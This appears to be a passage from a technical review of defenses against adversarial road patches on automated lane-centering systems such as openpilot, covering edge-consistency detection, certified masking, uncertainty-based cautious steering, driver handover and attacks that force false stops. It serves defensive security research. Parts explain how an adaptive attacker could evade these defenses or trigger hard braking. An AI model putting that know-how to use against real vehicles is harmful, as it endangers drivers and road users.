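Their detector extracts the edges from all three and compares them in pairs, using a standard measure of structural similarity. It reports an attack if at least two of the three pairs fall below a similarity threshold set on clean images. Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to make its edges agree more closely on clean images, which improved detection.

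The table gives the share of attacked images detected on the KITTI and Cityscapes driving datasets, with the thresholds set to flag 5% of clean images. Attack strength is the typical change per pixel, in levels out of 255.

| Change to the image | KITTI, strength 4 | KITTI, 8 | KITTI, 16 | Cityscapes, 4 | Cityscapes, 8 | Cityscapes, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack on the labels | 31% | 71% | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
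| PGD attack on labels, depth and edge agreement | 28% | 77% | 96% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| Orthogonal PGD | 26% | 62% | 99% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 49% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The attack in the second row used knowledge of the detector to try to keep the edges in agreement, but this barely changed the detection rate. Klingner and colleagues suggest that this aim conflicts with damaging the output, since a badly wrong output rarely has edges where the image has them. Orthogonal PGD, which had broken four detectors for image classifiers, did only slightly better. These results are fairly good evidence that the detector works against attacks that damage the whole output. However, it flagged random noise at least as often as it flagged most of the attacks, so a grainy night image might also trigger it.

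None of these tests used patches, and the method is poorly suited to detecting patches on the road. Paint and dirt are flat, so neither creates an edge in the depth map. If a patch bends the detected lane lines, only the comparison between image and labels changes much, and a single vote is not enough to raise the alarm. Lane lines also fill so few pixels that the bend would hardly change a similarity score for the whole image. At twenty frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate averages one false alarm per second.

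### How masking can give a proof

An attacker might defeat any of these detectors with a patch that nobody has tried yet. Certified masking rules this out for every patch up to a chosen size, whatever its position or content.

Let $f$ be the network, $x$ a clean image and $x'$ the same image with a patch in it. The defense uses masks $m_1, \dots, m_K$, chosen so that every possible patch position is completely hidden by at least one of them. If mask $m_k$ hides the patch, the two masked images are identical, and so are the network's answers:

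$$x \odot m_k = x' \odot m_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x \odot m_k) = f(x' \odot m_k).$$

The defense runs the network on the full image and under every mask, and raises an alarm unless all the answers agree. If the clean image passes this check, then $f(x) = f(x \odot m_k)$. If the patched image passes it too, then $f(x') = f(x' \odot m_k)$. Together these give

$$f(x') = f(x \odot m_k) = f(x).$$

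The patch either triggers an alarm or leaves the answer unchanged. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the network and all the masks.

The proof assumes that the same image without the patch would have passed. This can't be checked while driving, because the car's camera never captures the road without the patch. If the answers agree, that shows only that the network would give the same answer with the patch hidden. *MRCert* (2026) notes that such proofs concern robustness, not correctness, so the answer could still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

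The masks can be vertical strips. To cover every position of a patch $p$ pixels wide with strips $w$ pixels wide, each strip may start at most $w - p + 1$ pixels after the previous one. In an image 512 pixels wide, a patch 100 pixels wide requires 413 strips if each is 100 pixels wide, nine if each is 150 and five if each is 200. Wider strips save computing time, but a 200-pixel strip hides 39% of the image.

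### From one label to a label for every pixel

Early masking defenses protected image classifiers, which can often recognize a dog with part of the photo missing. A segmentation network has to label the hidden pixels as well. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, solve this by having a second network, $g$, fill in the hidden area from its surroundings, which is known as inpainting. The segmentation network then labels each completed image:

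$$S_k = f\big(g(x \odot m_k)\big).$$

Demasked smoothing works with any segmentation network without retraining. For each pixel, it compares the label from the original image with the labels from all the inpainted images, and raises an alert where they differ. The proof carries over to each pixel because a fully hidden patch cannot influence the inpainting either.

A stronger version, certified recovery, outputs a label that the patch cannot change, instead of just an alert. It divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and uses five masks, each of which shows every fifth column and hides the rest. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five completed images. The final label is the majority vote. If all five agreed on the clean image, at least three still give the same label after the attack. In general, if a patch can affect $T$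 of $K$ masked images, the proof requires

$$K \ge 2T + 1.$$

Recovery also avoids the problem of not having seen the clean image. If the votes on a patched image are unanimous, no single patch could change the result. Restoring the clean image only changes the pixels under one patch, so the clean image must have the same label. However, the network has to reconstruct the scene from a fifth of the image at a time.

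Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. With the network BEiT-B, which has a mean IoU of 53.1% without any defense, the results were:

| | Detection, patch of 1% of the image | Recovery, patch of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Mean IoU on clean images | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| Guaranteed recall, large classes such as road | 57.3% | 41.3% |
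| Guaranteed recall, all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| False alerts on correctly labelled pixels | 20.0% | none |

Guaranteed recall is the share of a class's true pixels that the network labels correctly and the proof protects, averaged over classes. It is much lower when small classes count as much as large ones. Lane lines would be among the hardest classes to protect, because they are thin and a patch can easily cover much of one.

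On a second dataset, COCO-Stuff, a different network certified 47.1% of pixels in detection and 29.5% in recovery. On ADE20K, detection still worked well for patches covering 5% of the image, while recovery declined gradually as patches grew to 2%. Detection and recovery both depend heavily on the inpainting. In a test on 200 images, leaving the hidden areas black instead reduced the certified share from 62.9% to 21.2% in detection and from 47.1% to 18.6% in recovery.

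### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Most newer masking work still concerns image classification. *CertMask* (2025) covers every possible patch position several times, so the number of network runs grows only linearly with the number of masks. It improved certified accuracy by up to 13.4% over PatchCleanser, an earlier masking defense, and kept accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, relax the requirement that all masked versions of a clean image agree. Their method, HiCert, can also certify images on which the masked versions disagree or the network is wrong. This would be valuable on roads, where hiding part of a lane could often change the output. *MRCert* aims to certify images that may already contain a patch, as a car on the road would need, but assumes that the patch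 is square.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certified segmentation networks fast enough for real-time use, with competitive accuracy on Cityscapes. They build the network so that its output can change only by a limited multiple of the change in its input. The resulting guarantee covers small changes to an image, not patches. The size of a change is usually measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. By that measure, dirt that brightens a region of 100 by 100 pixels by 30 levels is a large change, about eight times as large as changing every pixel of a 512 by 288 image by one level.

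### A road patch soon outgrows the certified size

No published study appears to have evaluated a certified patch defense on lane detection, whether on single images or with a car steering by the detected lanes. How well one would work can still be roughly estimated from the published patch sizes.

The fixed patch that Xu and colleagues used against a lane network covered 6.8% of the image (100 by 100 pixels out of 512 by 288). That is nearly seven times the patch size used for the main detection result of Yatsura and colleagues, and almost fourteen times the size used for their recovery result. It also exceeds the 5% at which detection still worked well.

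A patch on the road has no fixed size in the image. Take a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels and the horizon halfway up. A dirty road patch 5.4 m wide and 36 m long then grows as follows:

| Distance to the patch's near edge | Share of the image | Share of the image's width |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.2% | 11% |
| 20 m | 1.0% | 21% |
| 10 m | 4.2% | 42% |
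| 7 m | 8.7% | 60% |
| 4.2 m (bottom of the image) | 25% | 100% |

For vertical strips, the patch's width matters more than its area. A patch with the image's proportions is 10% as wide as the image if it covers 1% of the image, and 22% as wide if it covers 5%. Strips designed for the 1% size would fully hide the road patch only until the car is 42 m away, and strips designed for the 5% size only until it is 19 m away. At 29 m/s (65 mph), the car covers the last 19 m in about 0.7 seconds.

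The guarantee therefore ends before the most dangerous part of the attack. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) treats a road patch as taking effect when the car drives over it. By then, a vertical strip wide enough to hide the patch would hide the entire image. A horizontal strip would leave the sky and the road beyond the patch visible, but would hide nearly nine tenths of the road's height in the image.

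A mask could instead have the shape of the sheet, drawn in perspective. On a wide highway, this would leave the neighbouring lanes and the barriers visible, and a network might be able to infer the hidden lane from them. A narrow road would have far fewer visible features to infer it from.

Certified defenses are better suited to smaller markings. A patch 0.9 m wide stays within 10% of the image's width until the car is 7 m away. A certified defense might therefore protect against single stickers and force the attacker to lay something larger. It would protect against several stickers at once only if it were designed for them. The two stripes of sunlight needed in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* would count as two patches. For $N$ patches, recovery needs $K \ge 2NT + 1$ masks, so a second patch raises the minimum from five to nine, and the network then receives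 only a ninth of the image at a time.

### Painting the lane back in

The inpainting network has to redraw the road under each mask, including the lane lines. On a straight road, it could extend the visible parts. Where a bend starts under the mask, it has to predict the lane's path, and a straight continuation may look as natural as the real curve.

Even a good guess can fail the comparison, because a line redrawn 12 cm to one side may share no pixels with the real one. The defense would then raise alerts without any attack. It could still easily certify the bare asphalt on either side of the line, so the share of certified pixels could be high even if no line pixels were certified.

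Running time is a further obstacle. On five data-centre GPUs in parallel, certified detection took Yatsura and colleagues about two hours for 2,000 images, or 3.6 seconds per image. In that time, a car's camera captures 72 frames and a car at 65 mph travels 104 m. Recovery took about 2.2 seconds per image. The experiments were not designed for speed, and faster inpainting would help, but every mask still requires its own run of both networks.

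### From certified pixels to certified steering

Lane-centering software that fits a curve to the detected points can get the curve wrong even if most of the points are certified. Suppose it fits a straight line to 40 points, one for every metre ahead, and the defense certifies the first 36. An attacker who moves the last four sideways by 2 m turns the fitted line by 0.027 radians (1.5°). A car driving in that direction at 29 m/s moves 0.78 m sideways in one second, enough to reach a highway lane line. A cubic curve gives the last few points even more influence.

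With certified recovery, the car could leave out every point that lacks a unanimous vote, and the remaining points would be the same as without the patch. But if the patch covers both lines for 36 m, few points may remain, and the curve between them is again a guess.

The masks could also test the planned path directly. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the curvature that the system would steer for image $x$, and let the check pass if the curvature under every mask is within $\varepsilon$ of the curvature for the full image. If both the clean and the patched image pass, each is within $\varepsilon$ of the same masked result, so

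$$|\kappa(x') - \kappa(x)| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

This is a guarantee about steering, and it would also apply to a network that outputs a path without lane lines. To keep a car at 65 mph from drifting 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds, the change in curvature must stay below about 0.00028 per metre, which requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00014. Hiding any part of the road could then change the steering by no more than the difference between a straight road and a bend of 7 km radius. The system would probably fail this test often in normal driving, and each failure would be a false alarm. No published study appears to have tried it.

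Formal verification aims for the same kind of guarantee without masks. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tools for proving that a network's output stays within a permitted set $A$ for every input in a given set $X$. For a road patch, $X$ would have to contain every image that any permitted pattern could produce from any position the car might reach on its approach.

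A small program is easier to verify than a large network. Jackson and colleagues monitor lane lines with three image checks, which take a third as much code as the simple lane-finding software on their model car and far less than openpilot's network. The researchers consider formal verification of such a monitor difficult but more realistic than verifying a learned lane detector. Verification would prove only that the monitor carries out its checks as specified, not that those checks catch every false line.

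## Steering cautiously when the network is uncertain

A car may not need to detect an adversarial patch if it can tell that its lane detection has become unreliable and drive more carefully until the detection recovers. Jiao and colleagues built such a defense into openpilot. It uses the network's confidence in each lane line, which openpilot already computes. When that confidence drops, the defense changes the car's path, steering and speed.

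### Lane confidence drops before the car drifts

The idea came from an earlier experiment by the same group. In *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) drove openpilot over dirty road patches in a simulator and recorded the output of each part of the software. Confidence in both lane lines fell sharply about 10 m before the car reached the patch, and before it started to drift. At 20 m/s (45 mph), that is half a second of warning. Confidence hardly changed in normal driving or with patches that had no effect on the car.

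openpilot's planner already used this confidence, $c$, to weight its average of the lane centre and the network's predicted path, but in a way that didn't help. The planned path was roughly

$$\rho = c\,\frac{\rho_l + \rho_r}{2} + (1-c)\,\rho_{\text{path}}.$$

When confidence in the lines fell, the planner relied more on the predicted path, and the patch had bent that path too.

### Estimating how wrong each point could be

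In the defense by Jiao and colleagues, the software switches to a more cautious mode when confidence drops below a threshold. (Their pseudocode reverses this comparison, but their text is clear.) The software then estimates how far off each of a lane line's 192 points could be by adding two kinds of uncertainty.

Data uncertainty comes from the image itself, for instance because distant paint covers very few pixels. For each point, the network outputs a position $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$. If the true position is $y$, training minimizes

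$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\log\hat\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

A small variance lowers the first term but increases the penalty for position errors in the second. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so the network learns to output a large variance for the kinds of points it often misplaces.

Model uncertainty comes from a lack of similar images in the training data. To estimate it, the software runs the network 20 times on the same image with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network in each run, here with a probability of 0.2 per unit. On familiar images, the 20 answers should be close together. Their spread around the mean $\bar\mu$ gives the model uncertainty, and the total is the sum of the two variances:

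$$\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}(\mu_t - \bar\mu)^2, \qquad \sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{model}}^2.$$

A point with a data uncertainty of 0.3 m and a model uncertainty of 0.4 m therefore has a total uncertainty of 0.5 m. Jiao and colleagues found that the two kinds were usually similar in size. The uncertainty grew with distance and was relatively large as the car approached a patch. Even with 20 runs per image, the system processed about 20 images a second.

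### A narrower lane and a slower car

At each point, the software moves the left line to the right by a margin of $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ and the right line to the left by the margin at that point. It then fits a curve to each line, giving more weight to points with little data uncertainty. A wider margin leaves a narrower lane, and because the margin grows with distance, the two curves usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a triangle of road that the car can treat as safe.

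The new path favours the line with less uncertainty. If $s_l$ and $s_r$ are the uncertainties of the left and right lines, added up over all points, the path is

$$\rho_w = \frac{s_r\,\rho_l + s_l\,\rho_r}{s_l + s_r}, \qquad \rho = (1-c)\,\rho_w + c\,\rho_{\text{openpilot}}.$$

The lower the confidence, the less openpilot's original path counts.

This weighting has an awkward side effect. Take a straight lane 3.6 m wide, with an uncertainty of 0.3 m on the left and 0.2 m on the right. The formula puts $\rho_w$ at

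$$1.8 \times \frac{0.2 - 0.3}{0.2 + 0.3} = -0.36\ \text{m},$$

which is 36 cm to the right of the lane centre. The car moves toward the line that the network detects more reliably, even though neither line is in the wrong place. An attacker might be able to use this by making only one of the lines uncertain.

The defense also stores the network's output for the last 7 frames, or 0.35 seconds. While confidence is low, the planner uses the stored output with the highest confidence instead of the latest one. Each output covers about 100 m of road, and at 20 m/s the car travels only 7 m in 0.35 seconds, so a slightly old output is still useful.

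Jiao and colleagues also gave openpilot's MPC controller a penalty that rises exponentially as the car nears either edge of the narrowed lane. The penalty should partly offset the pull toward one line.

Finally, the car brakes as hard as the system allows until it reaches a set minimum speed. The far part of the lane is the most uncertain, and a slower car has more time before it gets there.

### How much the drift shrank

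Jiao and colleagues first tested the defense on recorded images of a straight four-lane highway, using a motion model to calculate where the car would go at 20 m/s. With unmodified openpilot, the patch pushed the car more than 1.5 m off course. The defense reduced this by 66.8%, to roughly half a metre. Reusing earlier frames accounted for part of the improvement. Braking did not contribute, because the recordings fixed the car's speed.

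They then ran closed-loop tests in a simulator, placing patches at three positions and letting the attack change 25% to 100% of each patch's pixels. Unmodified openpilot deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 m, and the defended version by 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55 to 91%. The defended version's largest deviation, 0.4 m, is well inside the highway margin of 0.735 m. On a narrow local road, however, 0.285 m is enough to put a car on the line, so a 0.4 m deviation would count as a successful attack.

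These are among the best closed-loop results for any defense against the dirty road patch, but Jiao and colleagues switched on all the measures together in their simulator tests, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from simply slowing down. They also do not report a false alarm rate. Their defended car drove normally on the clean highway clip, but worn paint, glare or a wet road at night could also lower the network's confidence in the lane, and the car would brake hard each time.

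*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) tested the general idea without an attacker. It trained a simulated driver to follow another vehicle while receiving information about how uncertain its perception was. The driver slowed down while its perception was degraded and closed the gap once it learned that its perception was correct again. However, it finished its task in only a third of the test drives under the conditions it had trained on. It also received accurate information about its uncertainty, which a car under attack may not.

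### An attacker who keeps the confidence high

Jiao and colleagues used patches computed against unmodified openpilot, with no reward for keeping confidence high, so the drop in confidence may just be a by-product of the attack. An adaptive attacker could add a penalty for every frame in which the confidence falls below the threshold. The same network outputs the confidence and the lane lines, so the gradients of both are equally easy to compute. If the confidence stays high enough, the car never narrows its lane or slows down, however effective those measures would be.

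Estimating uncertainty in every frame, instead of waiting for a drop in confidence, would make this harder but probably not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector for image classifiers that also measures how much the answers vary under dropout. It caught 75% of attacks on handwritten digits and 95% on small colour photographs when the attacker ignored it. The detector seemed fairly robust to their first attempt to fool it and the classifier together, still catching 60% of attacks, but a different way of setting up the optimization succeeded 98% of the time on the photographs.

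Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that this success required unusually large changes to the images. That is somewhat reassuring for image classifiers but less so for lane perception, because a dirty patch on the road is already a large change.

Ledda and colleagues attacked only the uncertainty, without trying to change the network's answer. By changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, they greatly reduced the uncertainty reported by every method they tested. Dropout tended to hold up best. Groups of separately trained networks held up worst, although many researchers consider them the better method. When a network labelled images pixel by pixel, uncertainty was hardest to reduce along the edges of objects. This might favour the defender, because lane lines are narrow and consist largely of edges, but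 openpilot outputs points instead of pixel labels.

The attacker may not even have to simulate the 20 random runs. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked a classifier's ordinary confidence score and found that this also corrupted its dropout uncertainty. For larger changes to the image, this attack did more damage than attacking the dropout uncertainty directly. One reason may be that dropout gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, think it significantly underestimates uncertainty and do not consider it a convincing defense by itself.

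None of these experiments involved lanes, and a road patch has to work over many frames from changing positions. Perhaps a pattern of dirt can't bend the detected line strongly without making it look less like a line. A marking that imitates paint doesn't have this limitation, so the bright stripes in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* could plausibly keep lane confidence high, though the study did not test a defense based on confidence.

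### Outlasting the frame memory

The memory of past frames is easier to defeat. If confidence drops half a second before the car reaches the patch, the last clean output leaves the 0.35-second memory while the car is still on clean road. From then on, all seven stored outputs come from images that contain the patch. A 36 m patch takes 1.8 seconds to cross at 20 m/s, so the software would have to remember at least 46 frames to keep a clean one until the car has crossed. By then, the old lane estimate would be less accurate, as it is when a tracking filter relies on its prediction for too long.

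Choosing the most confident frame creates a further weakness. An attacker who can produce one frame with a badly bent lane and high confidence controls what the planner receives until that frame leaves the memory. A patch that produces such a frame every seventh frame could be enough to keep that control. During the other six, the car would still brake and narrow its lane, but it would be following the wrong lines.

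### Handing over to the driver

Any system that detects attacks also needs a way to respond to them, but researchers have tested responses much less than detectors. *AD²*, for example, leaves switching to a backup controller for future work.

Handing control to the driver is the obvious choice for a supervised system. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* simulated how much this helps, using openpilot 0.9.7. Instead of computing patches, the study altered the curvature that the network outputs by amounts typical of a patch attack. Every attacked drive ended in an accident if nobody intervened. With only a simulated driver to help, the share of accidents prevented depended on the driver's reaction time:

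| Reaction time | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% |

Even a very alert driver failed in more than a fifth of the drives. A warning when lane confidence drops would help, but half a second of notice plus the roughly 0.9 seconds the patch takes is still well short of 2.5 seconds. The car therefore has to keep itself in its lane while the driver takes over.

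The driver may also see no reason for the alarm. In the shadow study, 83.6% of participants who watched simulated drives failed to notice the bright stripes. A driver who misses the stripes might assume the alarm is a glitch and switch lane centering straight back on.

### Slowing down and stopping

The car can slow down without the driver's help, but this takes time. Braking at 4 m/s² takes it from 20 to 16 m/s in a second. For the same steering, this lowers its sideways acceleration by 36%, which delays a departure from the lane but doesn't prevent it. Braking is also safe only if the car behind is far enough away. If two cars brake equally hard from 20 m/s and the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds late, they collide unless they were at least 30 m apart.

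A driverless car has no human driver to take over, so LD3, the defense by Shen and colleagues, stops the car in its lane. This leaves it stationary in moving traffic.

Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, did not prevent a collision in any of the Camry trials by Sato and colleagues. It never engaged, and the car hit the cardboard boxes all ten times, five times with its front and five times with its side. The false lane existed only in the software, so no patch could have interfered with the braking system. However, cardboard reflects radar weakly, and a real barrier might have been easier to detect.

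Braking when the collision warning sounded would not have prevented these collisions. The warning came on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 28 mph and was less than 6 m from the boxes. If it had braked at 8 m/s² from that point, it would still have hit them at about 18 mph.

In the simulations in *Safety Interventions*, emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented 41% of the accidents in which a false curvature pushed the car out of its lane. It did so because the car was catching up with a slower vehicle, which triggered the brakes before the car had left its lane. The dirty road patch targets cars with a clear road ahead, where nothing would trigger the brakes.

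Emergency braking could even lead to more accidents. When the attack falsified both the curvature and the distance to the vehicle ahead, a driver acting alone with a 2.5-second reaction time prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and openpilot's command limits reduced this to 50 to 52%, mainly because the braking system had priority and overrode the driver's steering. A car that brakes after a lane alarm should therefore still let the driver steer.

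### When the attacker wants the car to stop

If a car brakes hard whenever its lane detection seems unreliable, an attacker can stop it by making the detection unreliable. This is easier than steering it off the road, because the false lane doesn't have to bend in any particular direction or look consistent from frame to frame. Against the defense by Jiao and colleagues, an existing dirty road patch should work, since it already lowers the network's confidence. Ledda and colleagues describe attacks that raise a network's uncertainty as a threat to its availability, though they did not test any.

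In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) show that cautious rules can cause needless stops even when perception is correct. They searched the planning software of two open-source driverless systems, Apollo and Autoware, for situations in which harmless objects keep a car from driving as planned. They found nine flaws, seven of which could stop a car permanently. In some cases, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road were enough.

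One of the flaws involves a safety margin in Apollo. The software keeps 0.4 m clear of every stationary object and treats the lane as blocked if less than the car's width of 2.11 m remains. Boxes just outside both edges of a 2.7 m lane leave

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9\ \text{m},$$

so the car stops, although the whole lane is free. A smaller margin would fix this but bring the car closer to real obstacles.

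Wan and colleagues list several possible motives for an attacker, including harming a rival company's service and causing traffic jams. The attacker can also choose where the car brakes, such as on a highway exit ramp. Outside help may be slow. They describe a Waymo car that got stuck at traffic cones for more than ten minutes. Remote operators tried twice to help and made the problem worse, and a crew had to drive out to it.

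*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack designed to cause hard braking directly, using a pattern printed for the side of a car. As another car drives past, the changing viewing angle makes its software place the patterned car closer and closer to its own path, as if the patterned car were cutting in. In tests on recorded drives, the attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. It targets vehicle detection, so it would bypass a lane defense, but it illustrates that researchers now treat a false stop as a goal in itself.

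A milder response gives such an attacker less to gain. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² along a 36 m patch slows from 45 to 24 mph, which could surprise the driver behind. At 1 m/s² it slows only to about 41 mph, whether the alarm is real or false. But such gentle braking does almost nothing to keep the car in its lane. The car needs to steer using a lane estimate that the patch has not affected, from a map or another sensor, for the second or two until it has passed the patch.
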